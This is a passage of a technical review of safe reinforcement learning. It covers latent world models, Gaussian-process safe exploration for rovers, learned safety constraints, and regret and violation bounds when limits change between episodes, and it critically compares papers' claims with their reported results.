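A table of windows is useless for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Deep learning methods instead train a neural network to compress the history into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and to update it after each step.

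In 2022, Hogewind and colleagues trained such a network to predict the next image, the reward and the cost. A second network, the safety critic, estimates each action's long-run cost from the latent state. A penalty λ on that cost rises and falls as in the primal-dual algorithm. They had to set λ from the costs the agent actually incurred, because the critic's estimates were so biased that using them kept the agent from learning safe policies.

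The agent ended up within the cost limit of 25 per episode on nearly all of six simulated navigation tasks. A four-legged robot slightly exceeded the limit until the learning rate of λ was tripled, which also lowered its reward. When the robot had to push a box that blocked its view, it stayed safe but earned little reward. In one task, an agent whose policy used the latent state as input earned more than one whose policy used a window of recent observations, and both were safe by the end of training. Training began with 60,000 steps of random actions.

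Later work gives the learner extra information during training that it won't have afterwards. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on camera images and another on data from the simulator, such as the positions of hazards. The critics use both models, but the policy uses only the first, so the trained robot needs only its camera. On one set of tasks, this raised the average reward from 4.52 to 10.68 compared with a similar agent without the extra data, but the average cost did not improve (4.59 compared with 4.24).

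The paper describes the agent as meeting its constraints with almost no cost, but its tables disagree. The cost limit was 2 per episode.

| Task | Reward and cost, compared with older algorithms | Reward and cost, compared with a teacher–student method |
|---|---|---|
| Car, reach a goal | 14.5 and 4.2 | 17.4 and 0.9 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 9.6 and 12.5 | 6.0 and 2.0 |
| Point robot, push a box | 15.6 and 0.4 | 17.1 and 1.2 |
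| Racing car, reach a goal | 18.2 and 6.8 | 11.0 and 1.2 |

In the first comparison, the agent exceeded its limit on three of the four tasks, once by a factor of six. The older algorithms' average costs were much higher, between 25 and 39, but their limit was 25.

Huang and colleagues prove that an agent that sees the true state can achieve at least as high a value as one that doesn't, but this theorem doesn't bound violations. They apply the same inequality to cost and conclude that agents without the extra data underestimate risk. This treats the agent as if it were trying to maximise cost. For an agent that tries to avoid cost, the inequality reverses. In the earlier example with two identical corridors, an agent that sees the true state never falls down the shaft, and one that doesn't falls half the time, so the full-visibility value understates the second agent's risk. The trained critics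 avoid this error in principle, because they estimate the cost of the actual policy.

A learned memory can also lack the quantity that the safety rule constrains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter lifted it in all 20 trials with a thermal camera but failed to in 17 with an ordinary camera.

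The usual accuracy score had given little warning, because most moments were safe and a high score was easy to get. A simple classifier could tell safe from unsafe moments with 87% accuracy from the ordinary images and 97% from the thermal ones. The gap was much wider in how much the images reduced the uncertainty about safety, at 22% for the ordinary images and 80% for the thermal ones.

Kim and colleagues then trained the model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. With only the ordinary camera, the robot now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But the images contained no more information about temperature than before, so the robot still couldn't tell when the wax was about to overheat. It lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

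In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The model based on the camera alone gave a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that went on to cause a spill. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with conformal prediction, using 50 recorded spills to choose the predicted risk at which the robot must stop. If new trials resemble the recorded ones, the robot should spill from a full bottle about 12% of the time. It spilled in 7 of 50 trials with the camera alone and in the same number with an added touch sensor. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, however, the robot poured in 60% of trials with the touch sensor and 18% with the camera alone.

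## How can an agent explore when the safe region is unknown and may shrink?

In most of the methods so far, the designer can say in advance which situations are unsafe. But a rover on unmapped ground may know exactly where it is and not know which nearby slopes are too steep. It has to learn the safety rule by measuring. It can do this without leaving the safe region if safety varies little between nearby places and changes slowly over time, and if the designer knows limits on both kinds of variation.

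### Predicting safety from nearby measurements

Goodall used Gaussian processes, which give predictions with error bars, to model how a machine moves. Here, a Gaussian process predicts a safety value r(s) for each cell s, and a cell is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h.

A function called the kernel sets how strongly the values of two cells are correlated. From the kernel and the measurements so far, the model computes a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which give the confidence interval

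μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where a larger β means more caution. The robot treats a cell as safe only if the lower end of the interval is at least h.

Suppose h is 0, and before measuring anything the robot expects a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The correlation between cells d apart is exp(−d²/8). The robot measures exactly 1.5 in its own cell. For the next cell, the correlation is 0.88, the mean is 1.32 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The lower end of the interval, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.38. This is above h, so the robot may go there. Two cells away, the lower end is −0.68, so the robot has to measure somewhere closer to that cell before it can enter.

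### Getting there and getting back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this into an exploration algorithm, SafeMDP, which assumes that safety values never change. The algorithm starts from a small set of cells that the designer knows to be safe. A new cell s must pass three tests.

The cell s must be close enough to a known safe cell s′ that l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, where l(s′) is the lower end of the interval at s′ and L is the most that safety can change per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant). The robot must also be able to reach the cell in one move from the known safe set. Finally, it must be able to return to that set by a path of any length through cells that pass the distance test. Without this last condition, the robot could enter a crater that has a safe floor but walls it can't climb.

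Among the cells that pass, the robot looks for expanders, which are cells where a good reading would certify new ones. It goes to the expander it is least sure about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe cell and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every cell it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires movement to be deterministic and known in advance.

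The algorithm was tested on a height map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm limited it to 25°. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return test soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that kept the return test but ignored slopes crossed a crater's edge. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

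### When a safe place can become unsafe

SafeMDP's safe set only grows, but at the Moon's poles, where a solar-powered rover must stay in sunlight, a lit cell can be dark a day later. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) extends SafeMDP to this case with an algorithm called ST-SafeMDP. Like SafeMDP, it assumes that the rover knows its position and that its moves are deterministic and known. The paper excludes binary hazards, such as rocks and cliffs, and hazards that appear suddenly between time steps.

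The kernel now covers time as well as space, so a measurement becomes less informative as it ages. In the example above, suppose one time step weakens the correlation as much as one cell of distance. After one step, the measured cell has a lower end of 0.38, the same as the neighbouring cell had at the time of the measurement. The neighbouring cell's lower end is now −0.09, so the robot may not enter it.

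ST-SafeMDP's kernel is the sum of a spatial part, a temporal part and their product. The product lets the kernel represent one ridge on the Moon moving into the light as another moves out of it. Without the product, every cell would brighten and darken together.

The return test needs a bigger change. Suppose a robot's lower bound in cell A is 0.5 above the threshold, and safety can fall by at most 0.1 per step and 0.2 per cell. After t steps, that measurement certifies every cell within a radius of

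(0.5 − 0.1t) / 0.2 cells.

The radius is 2.5 cells at first, 1.5 after two steps and zero after five. Under SafeMDP, the robot could leave A and rely on being able to return at any time. Here, the safety value at A may be 0.2 below the threshold after seven steps, so a path back to the earlier safe set may lead to an unsafe state.

The robot therefore needs a path to the next step's safe set, but that set depends on the one after it, and so on. Wachi and colleagues avoid this endless dependence with a conservative forecast. When the robot plans its move for step t, it has measurements up to step t − 1. It subtracts the possible loss over two steps from them to find the cells that will still be safe at step t + 1 if the assumed limits hold. It may enter a cell only if it can be in one of those safe cells one move later.

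This test checks only one move ahead, so the rover can become trapped even if each cell passes. For example, a spur of lit ground might go dark in three steps when the rover needs four to leave it. The safety theorem covers the moves the algorithm makes from its certified set, but it doesn't guarantee that the set will never be empty.

### Planning for the worst readings

To make an empty set less likely, Wachi and colleagues choose the next cell to maximise the total number of certified cells over all remaining steps, assuming that every later measurement is as unfavourable as possible.

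The objective favours cells with a large margin. In the example, where distance is the number of moves in four directions, a margin of 0.5 certifies 13 cells at steps 0 and 1, five at steps 2 and 3, and one at steps 4 and 5, for a total of 38. A margin of 0.3 gives only 12. The algorithm goes to the neighbouring cell with the highest μ + 3w, where w is the width of the confidence interval, and prefers expanders if there are any. It doesn't compute the objective's worst case exactly.

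The first test used 100 randomly generated maps of 20 by 20 cells. The second used a square kilometre near the Moon's south pole, divided into ten-metre cells, over about 15 days. In the table, precision is the share of cells classed as safe that were in fact safe, and recall is the share of safe cells that the rover identified.

| Method | Failures in 100 synthetic runs | Unsafe actions on the Moon | Precision, synthetic and lunar | Recall, synthetic and lunar |
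|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.24 |
| No product term in the kernel | 25 | 14 | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.22 |
| Change over time ignored | 36 | 17 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.28, 0.21 |
| Exploration without a safety rule | 100 | 55 | – | – |
| Random moves | 100 | 47 | – | – |

The comparison clearly shows that the model of time helps. However, zero failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.6%, and neither test matches the theorem's assumptions well. The algorithm assumed that neighbouring cells could never differ by more than 0.1, but in the synthetic maps the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.48 (if cells are one unit apart).

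The lunar data came from five real images, and linear interpolation filled in the other time steps, so every change was gradual. Even so, the assumed limit on change, 0.01, may have been too low. If it applies per time step, it allows a cell to lose about 0.5 between two real images, but a cell that passes from full light into full shadow loses 2. The rover presumably stayed safe because the Gaussian process predicted well and because the rover was cautious enough to miss three-quarters of the safe cells.

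### How far to trust the error bars

The theorems for SafeMDP and ST-SafeMDP both set

β = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ),

where B bounds how large and rough the safety function can be, and γ is the most information that t measurements can provide about it. Even if γ were only 1, after 100 measurements with δ = 0.05 the interval would extend about 363 standard deviations each way, and the robot could certify almost nothing.

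Both papers therefore used β = 2 in their experiments, which places each bound of the interval 1.41 standard deviations from the mean. If the model is right, the true value at a given cell has a 7.9% chance of lying below the interval. Turchetta and colleagues state that this setting aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run.

SafeMDP builds on SafeOpt, a method that tunes a machine's settings by trying only those it can certify as safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced the proven bounds with a constant, which voids the safety guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper that their paper summarizes, ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with such a constant and found that it can lead to safety violations.

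Newer formulas give much narrower intervals that are still valid, but they also need the bound B. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers cannot derive B from what they know about a machine, and their experiments show that setting B too low causes significant violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from data and proves that the result is safe with high probability. The proof assumes that the true function's size and roughness come from the same distribution as those of randomly generated functions, which is hard to check for a particular machine.

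Fiedler and colleagues' solution, LoSBO, drops the Gaussian process from the safety test. The test uses only known limits on how fast safety changes and on measurement noise, as in the example with the shrinking radius. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose what to try next, so a bad model wastes trials but doesn't endanger the machine. The limit on change has a physical meaning, and an engineer can often get it from physics or a good simulator.

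*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, is less critical of such shortcuts, noting that they may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That seems fair for tuning a laboratory motor, where damage from a violation can be repaired, but it is a poor argument for using them on a rover that nobody can reach.

### Tracking a moving safe region

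*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to conditions that change over time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, chooses settings rather than moving between states, so it doesn't need to check that it can get back to a safe one. At each step, it widens the old confidence intervals by the most that safety could have changed and intersects them with the new ones. It then certifies a setting only if the setting would remain safe after the largest possible change in the next step. The certified set can shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops and someone has to decide what the machine should do.

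The proven safety guarantee is that, with high probability, every certified setting is safe at every step. The performance guarantee is weaker and applies only once conditions stop changing. It compares the result with the best setting in a region that excludes everything within a margin of the safety limit, and this margin includes all the change allowed over the run. If the allowed change is 0.1 per step for 20 steps, the margin is at least 2. After a long drift, the comparison may therefore cover little more than the settings known to be safe at the start.

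In a simulated station with three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and the total loss in performance was 74.9% higher. The sets still contained some unsafe settings, although the paper describes the method as ensuring safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on change are difficult to estimate in practice. Their appendix includes a version without these limits, but it relies on the Gaussian process alone and so has the same problem with the error bars.

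These results are about choices with an immediate outcome. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) notes that the theory of drifting Gaussian processes is most developed for such problems and doesn't cover policies learned from whole runs.

A learner also needs time to adjust after a change. In a survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), safety has to last for the agent's whole lifetime, including these periods of adjustment, and the designer often doesn't know the constraints on future episodes. A later paper, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), makes the speed of adjustment part of the safety test. A neural network summarises current conditions as a list of numbers, and another forecasts that list a few steps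 ahead. The size of the forecast change, divided by the largest change from which the agent has shown it can recover, gives a ratio ρ. If ρ exceeds 1, the permitted risk falls from τ₀ to

τ = τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1),

where λ sets how strongly the limit reacts. With τ₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, a forecast change 1.5 times what the agent can handle halves the permitted risk to 0.1. A shield then replaces any action above that limit with the least risky one available.

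In simulated motorway merging, this reduced violations mainly in the short periods after traffic conditions changed. But conditions switched at random with a probability of 0.5 at each step, so the current traffic gives almost no information about the traffic ten steps later, at the end of the forecast. The measure of recovery is also biased in the agent's favour, because it counts only the changes from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovers from one large change in ten, the nine failures are left out.

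### Learning the rule from labelled behaviour

A rover's sensors can measure how steep a slope is, but no sensor can tell whether a car is driving recklessly. A person who watches a recording can often label the driving as reckless or not, even if they can't write down the rule. Two methods learn the rule from these labels.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) presents a method for learning safety rules that depend on history. In one task, a simulated walker's average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a limit, so its current speed alone doesn't show whether it is following the rule. A recurrent neural network estimates the probability that each step is safe given the steps before it. The product of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the whole run is safe. For a run of 100 steps at 0.999 each, the product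 is 0.90, and changing one of those steps to 0.1 lowers it to 0.09. The policy also takes the network's memory as an input, much as it would take an automaton's state.

For each task, a script labelled about 400,000 runs by an agent that had no safety rule, and the model was trained on these labelled runs. It classified 97–99% of runs correctly. Policies were then trained to keep the true rule in at least 90% of runs. They met this target but earned less reward than the unconstrained agent. Policies that couldn't see the model's memory did worse on three tasks.

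How Low and Kumar set the penalty for risk also mattered. Averaging the predicted probabilities directly left every task short of the target. They instead average the logarithms, which is stricter. If half the runs score 1 and half score 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.9, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.894, which misses a target of 0.9.

*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) presents a method that learns the unknown parameters of a safety rule. The designer supplies the form of the rule, such as "always speed ≤ c", and the method finds c. The rule is written in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies the operators of temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed. An STL formula is either true or false for a given run, and it also has a robustness value, which is the margin by which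 the run keeps or breaks the rule. For "always drive at 3 m/s or less", the robustness value is 3 minus the highest speed in the run.

The method alternates between two levels. At the upper level, an optimiser chooses values for a rule so that it best separates the runs labelled safe from those labelled unsafe, giving equal weight to both kinds of error. At the lower level, a learner trains a policy to follow this rule. An expert labels 50 runs of the policy, which are added to the data, and the cycle repeats until enough of the new runs are safe. Each of the three tasks started with 20 labelled runs. They took 9, 17 and 6 cycles on average, which required between 320 and 870 labels in total. In these experiments, a program that knew the true rule supplied the labels instead of an expert.

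| Task | True rule | Learned rule | Violations per episode: no rule, true rule, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run in a circle between two walls | x between −1.20 and 1.0 | x between −0.93 and 1.064 | 390.3, 1.41, 8.39 |
| Reach goals among eight hazards | Eight positions | Mostly close, one off by 0.6 | 48.8, 4.9, 24.3 |
| Run fast under a speed limit | 3.2096 | 3.3521 | 957.6, 1.67, 0.62 |

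The paper states that the method reached zero violations in two of the three tasks, but none of these averages is zero. Although STL can express deadlines, the method learns only positions and speeds, and all three rules have the form "always stay out of this region". *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023), an earlier version for grid worlds, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the rule and included theorems on convergence and error. The 2024 paper states that its method does not guarantee a safe policy.

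Both methods also let the agent break the rule while it learns, because they need examples of unsafe runs. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces an STL rule throughout training, but the designer must supply the complete rule.

### What a wrongly learned rule does to the guarantee

If a shield limits the probability of breaking the *learned* rule to δ, the probability of breaking the true rule is at most δ plus the probability that a run follows the learned rule but breaks the true one. A shield cannot reduce this second term because it checks only the learned rule.

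If the learned rule is too strict, the agent only loses reward. The left wall in the table is an example, since the agent stays 0.27 further from it than necessary. The learned speed limit is too loose, so a policy that always runs at 3.3 satisfies it while breaking the true limit at every step. One of the eight learned hazards is 0.6 from its true position and has a radius of 0.4, so most of the real hazard lies outside it.

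High accuracy on labelled runs doesn't rule out such errors. The learned speed limit made no mistakes on its labelled data only because no run in the data had a top speed between 3.2096 and 3.3521. An agent that gets more reward for running faster has an incentive to move into that gap. Low and Kumar's network has the same problem. Its 97–99% accuracy was measured on runs by an agent that wasn't trying to satisfy the network, whereas training a policy against the network favours high-reward runs that it wrongly classes as safe.

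Both papers check the final policy against fresh labels, which helps. But on two tasks, 46 safe runs out of 50 are enough to end Yifru and Baheri's procedure, and that result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 19%. The method also repeats the test after every cycle, which raises the chance of passing by luck.

When a rule has a single limit, a designer can avoid the more dangerous error, setting it too high, by choosing the lowest value that fits the expert's labels. If the fastest run labelled safe reached 3.1 and the slowest one labelled unsafe reached 3.4, every limit between them fits the data, but only 3.1 is certain not to be too high. This works if the labels are correct and the true limit hasn't changed since the expert gave them. If the true limit can fall by 0.05 a month, the designer has to lower the chosen limit by the same amount each month until new labels arrive.

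## How much violation must be accepted when limits change between episodes?

A learner that discovers a new limit only by breaking it can't avoid all violations. If limits change slowly, the total violation can grow much more slowly than the number of episodes. If they change arbitrarily, whether this is still possible depends on which policy the learner is compared with.

### Counting lost reward and violations

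Let Rₜ(π) and Cₜ(π) be the expected reward and cost of policy π in episode t, let dₜ be that episode's limit, and let πₜ be the policy the learner uses. After T episodes, the regret against a fixed reference policy π* is

Σₜ [Rₜ(π*) − Rₜ(πₜ)].

For a moving reference, πₜ* replaces π* in the formula, where πₜ* is the best policy that meets the limit of episode t.

The excess in episode t is eₜ = Cₜ(πₜ) − dₜ, which is negative when the learner stays below the limit. Researchers add it up in two ways:

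violation with cancellation = max(0, Σₜ eₜ),

violation without cancellation = Σₜ max(0, eₜ).

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example alternates between spending five minutes too long on the pavement in one round and five minutes less than allowed in the next. After 100 rounds, the violation with cancellation is zero, although the robot broke the limit in half of them. Without cancellation, the violation is 250 minutes. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) calls the measure with cancellation weaker for this reason.

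Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, uses a measure between the two called "budget violation", which is the largest total excess over any stretch of consecutive rounds. For the alternating robot, it is five minutes. If all 50 long rounds came first, it would be 250 minutes, while the violation with cancellation would still be zero. Budget violation equals the reserve, such as battery charge, that the operator needs to cover the excess. It makes sense for energy, where lower use later can offset the excess, but not for collisions, because later safe rounds don't undo a pedestrian's injury.

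### Why arbitrary changes defeat every learner

In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved that if constraints can change arbitrarily, regret and violation can't both grow more slowly than time, even when slack in some episodes can offset violations in others. Their proof uses a game with two actions, similar to a robot choosing between two routes each morning before it knows whether the day's limit is strict or lenient.

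| Route | Strict day | Lenient day |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Reward 1, one minute over the limit | Reward 1, one minute under |
| Detour | Reward −1, one minute under | Reward 0, one minute under |

An opponent chooses which days are strict, and it makes every day strict until the robot has taken the shortcut on at most three quarters of the days so far. If that never happens, the robot's average excess stays above half a minute per day, so its total violation grows in proportion to time.

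Suppose it happens after 1,000 days. The robot has then earned 750 − 250 = 500. The opponent makes the next 1,000 days lenient, and the robot can earn at most 1,000 more, bringing its total to at most 1,500. A robot that took the shortcut every day would have earned 2,000, and 1,000 minutes of slack would have cancelled its 1,000 minutes of excess. The regret is therefore at least 500, and the opponent starts again. Mannor and colleagues show that the regret keeps returning to at least an eighth of the number of days so far.

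How the robot should behave on the strict days depends on whether lenient days will follow, and it could not find that out with more computing power or a better algorithm.

### The choice of reference policy

The reference in this proof breaks the limit on half the days and meets it only on average. Stricter references earn much less over the same 2,000 days.

| Reference | What it does | Reward |
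|---|---|---|
| Fixed, complies on average | Takes the shortcut every day | 2,000 |
| Moving, complies every day in expectation | Tosses a coin on strict days, takes the shortcut on lenient ones | 1,000 |
| Fixed, complies every day in expectation | Tosses a coin every day | 500 |

The moving reference is easier for a learner to match than a fixed one here because it has to respect each day's limit, although moving references are usually harder to match. It earns half a unit per day when half the days are strict, which Mannor and colleagues prove is the highest long-run reward that any learner can guarantee in this game.

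The impossibility disappears when the learner is compared with a fixed reference that complies every time. Aggarwal reports that if the learner sees the exact constraint after each round, existing methods keep regret to order √T and violation without cancellation to order √T log T, however the constraints change. These methods are for online convex optimisation, where the learner picks a point from a convex set in each round and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) obtains order √T for both quantities, up to logarithmic factors, in full MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. The 2009 theorem implies that its reference must also be stricter than one that complies only on average.

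*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise in which the reference must stay within budget over every window of K rounds. With K = 1 it must do so in every round, and with K = T only over the whole run.

A learner can have low regret against a strict reference policy and still be nearly useless. Suppose the robot may use the pavement for 20 minutes on most days but not at all on the day of a street parade. A fixed policy that complies every day must stay off the pavement all year, so a learner can match it without ever using the pavement.

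### What slow change buys

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, study full MDPs in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities may all change between episodes. They limit the total change with a variation budget B, which adds up the differences between consecutive episodes. A model that changes only a few times has a small budget, even if each change is abrupt. The designer must know the budget in advance. A second budget covers changes in the best policy. In the rates below, B stands for both budgets together.

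Their algorithm is a form of primal-dual learning, which raises a penalty while costs are too high. It periodically discards its old data and resets its policy to random actions. The best time between resets follows from a trade-off. Ignoring constants, an estimate from W episodes has a statistical error of about 1/√W, while the model drifts by about BW/T in that time. The two are equal when W = (T/B)^(2/3), and the total error over all episodes is then

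T/√W = T^(2/3) · B^(1/3).

For a million episodes and B = 1, this means keeping 10,000 episodes of data and accepting a total error of 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. With B = 1,000, it means keeping 100 episodes and accepting an error of 0.1 per episode. If B grows in proportion to T, so does the total error, and the bound no longer guarantees that the error per episode shrinks as T grows.

Regret and violation both grow at this rate if some policy in every episode satisfies the limit by at least a known margin γ. The ideal penalty is then at most H/γ, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 20 steps, this bound is 10 for a margin of 2 and 200 for a margin of 0.1.

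The alternative condition needs no margin, but the designer must know how much the costs and transitions will change within each block of episodes between resets. An electricity company with a demand forecast might know this, as might the designer of a maze with fixed walls and a moving target, where only the reward changes. Without a margin, the penalty can grow without limit, so the algorithm damps it and adds the known change to its cost estimates. The rates are worse than with a margin. With B = 1 and a million episodes, the designer can choose about 32,000 for both regret and violation, or 10,000 for regret and 100,000 for violation, or something in between.

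For an MDP with 20 states, four actions, ten steps and γ = 1, the factors omitted here multiply the first rate by about 3,700. The bound then exceeds the largest possible violation until the learner has completed about 50 million episodes.

Ding and Lavaei motivate their work with collision avoidance in driving, yet their measure of violation lets episodes that stay within the limits offset episodes that exceed them. They defend this measure with examples from supply chains and energy, where a surplus can make up for a shortage. By "safe exploration" they mean that the limits hold on average in the long run.

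*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) also uses a moving reference and allows cancellation, but for bandits, which have a few actions and no states. Its algorithm's violation is of order √T however the limits change, provided one fixed mix of actions stays below all of them by a margin. The algorithm's regret is at most of order √(PT), where P is the total change in the best policy. If P = 10 and T is a million, √(PT) is about 3,200.

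### Occasional disturbances and steady drift

A different measure of change suits limits that are usually constant. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) defines the corruption C as the total distance between each episode's average costs and one fixed set of costs, chosen to minimize that total. If one cost differs from its fixed value by 1 during 500 of a million episodes, C is 500. If it shifts permanently by 1 halfway through, C is 500,000, although this change adds only 1 to the variation budget.

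*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) gives a bandit method that keeps both regret and violation, counted without cancellation, to order √T + C without knowing C. Here C counts only changes in the constraints, so the rewards may vary arbitrarily. An earlier method for full MDPs had the same rate, but its C also counted changes in the rewards. In the example with 500 disturbed episodes, √T + C is 1,500.

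This requires the learner to see the cost of every action after each round. If it sees only the cost of the action it took, the violation rate stays the same, but the regret rises to √T + C√T, which is about 501,000 in the example, or half of the largest possible regret. The regret depends on C because it is measured against a demanding reference, a policy that complies only on average, as in the 2009 proof. Stradi and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to accept a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward, where ρ is the margin by which some policy satisfies every limit. With a margin of 0.25, that fraction is one fifth.

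For limits that drift steadily, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, give a violation rate without cancellation of

√(Tδ) + Tδ,

where T is the number of rounds and δ is the most that the constraint can change per round. Leaving out constants, a million rounds with δ = 0.0001 give 10 + 100 = 110, against 1,000 for the usual √T rate. The advantage vanishes quickly. With δ = 0.001 the result is 1,032, and with δ = 0.01 it is 10,100. The paper's introduction gives the rate as √(Tδ) alone, although the other term is ten times as large in the first example.

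The bound can't be complete as printed, because it gives zero violation when δ = 0, yet a learner that starts without knowing a fixed limit may violate that limit in the first round. The bound also applies only to online convex optimisation. It assumes that each constraint is fully visible after the round and that a single choice satisfies all the constraints by a margin. The designer must know this margin, but not the choice.

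If the constraint instead jumps K times over T rounds and is constant in between, the rate is √(KT), or about 3,200 for ten jumps in a million rounds. Even if the constraint follows a cycle of fixed length, such as a daily one, the violation bound grows in proportion to T.

### Limits that the learner must estimate

The learner may also observe only noisy samples of the limit. Zuo and He (2025) study this case in full MDPs in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*. Their agent receives a random sample of the limit at each state and action it visits, and averages the samples from the most recent fraction of all episodes, such as the last half. It then adds or subtracts an error margin, depending on whether the designer prefers caution or exploration. Regret and violation with cancellation are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

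Zuo and He's error margin depends only on the number of visits, so it can hold only if the average threshold stays fixed, even though they say the threshold's distribution may change over time. If the average threshold moves by 0.0001 per episode, then after 10,000 episodes an estimate averaged over the last half lags by about 2,500 episodes, or 0.25. The lag keeps growing while the margin shrinks.

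Noise is a more basic obstacle when slack in one round can't offset a violation in another. Aggarwal compares a situation where the limit is fixed but the robot's meter is wrong by θ in a random direction each round with one where the meter is exact but the limit itself moves by θ at random. The robot gets the same readings in both. If it keeps its distance from the average limit, it loses reward unnecessarily in the first situation, and if it goes right up to the average limit, it breaks the actual limit half the time in the second. For every learner, either the regret in the first or the violation in the second is at least θT/3 over T rounds, which is about 33,000 for θ = 0.1 and a million rounds. Knowing that the noise is normally distributed, and how large it is, barely helps. Budget violation can still be kept to order √(T log T), because random errors in the readings largely cancel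 over many rounds.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, come closest to a guarantee for each individual episode. In their full MDPs, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of the run. The learner must start with a policy whose expected cost it knows to be below the limit by a margin d, and the costs must come from a fixed distribution, though the rewards may change arbitrarily.

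Before each episode, the learner chooses at random between the known policy and a new one. Suppose the limit is 20 minutes, the known policy takes 15 on average, and the new one might average up to 30. The learner picks the known policy with probability 2/3, because (2/3) × 15 + (1/3) × 30 = 20. The expected time meets the limit when averaged over both choices, but in an episode that uses the new policy it may be 30 minutes.

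The algorithm first uses these coin tosses to look for a known policy with a larger margin. If the largest possible margin is ρ, the algorithm's regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, this is about 2,200, compared with 100,000 for the same approach without the search. The method doesn't cover drifting limits, because the starting policy may become unsafe.

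### What an operator can rely on

| Method | Setting | What may change | Violation, without constants and most logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | Full MDP | Everything, within budget B | T^(2/3) · B^(1/3), with cancellation |
| Zuo and He | Full MDP | Random thresholds around a fixed average | √T, with cancellation |
| *An Optimistic Algorithm* | Full MDP | Rewards and costs, arbitrarily | √T, without cancellation |
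| Zuo and Stradi | Full MDP | Rewards arbitrarily, costs at random around a fixed average | None in expected cost |
| Stradi and colleagues | Bandit | Rewards arbitrarily, costs with corruption C | √T + C, without cancellation |
| Si Salem | Bandit | Rewards and costs | √T, with cancellation |
| Liu and colleagues | Online convex optimisation | Constraints, by δ per round | √(Tδ) + Tδ, without cancellation |
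| Aggarwal | Online convex optimisation | Everything, with noisy readings | √(T log T), budget violation |

A bound without cancellation limits the total violation, so an operator can use it to limit the number of bad rounds. If the total is at most 110, at most 110 rounds can exceed the limit by 1 or more, and at most 1,100 by 0.1 or more. The bound doesn't identify those rounds, so it can't guarantee that any particular round is safe. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026), which concerns deadlines for fresh data, points out that even a total violation that never grows can include a missed deadline. A bound with cancellation doesn't even limit the number of bad rounds, because good rounds can offset any number of them.

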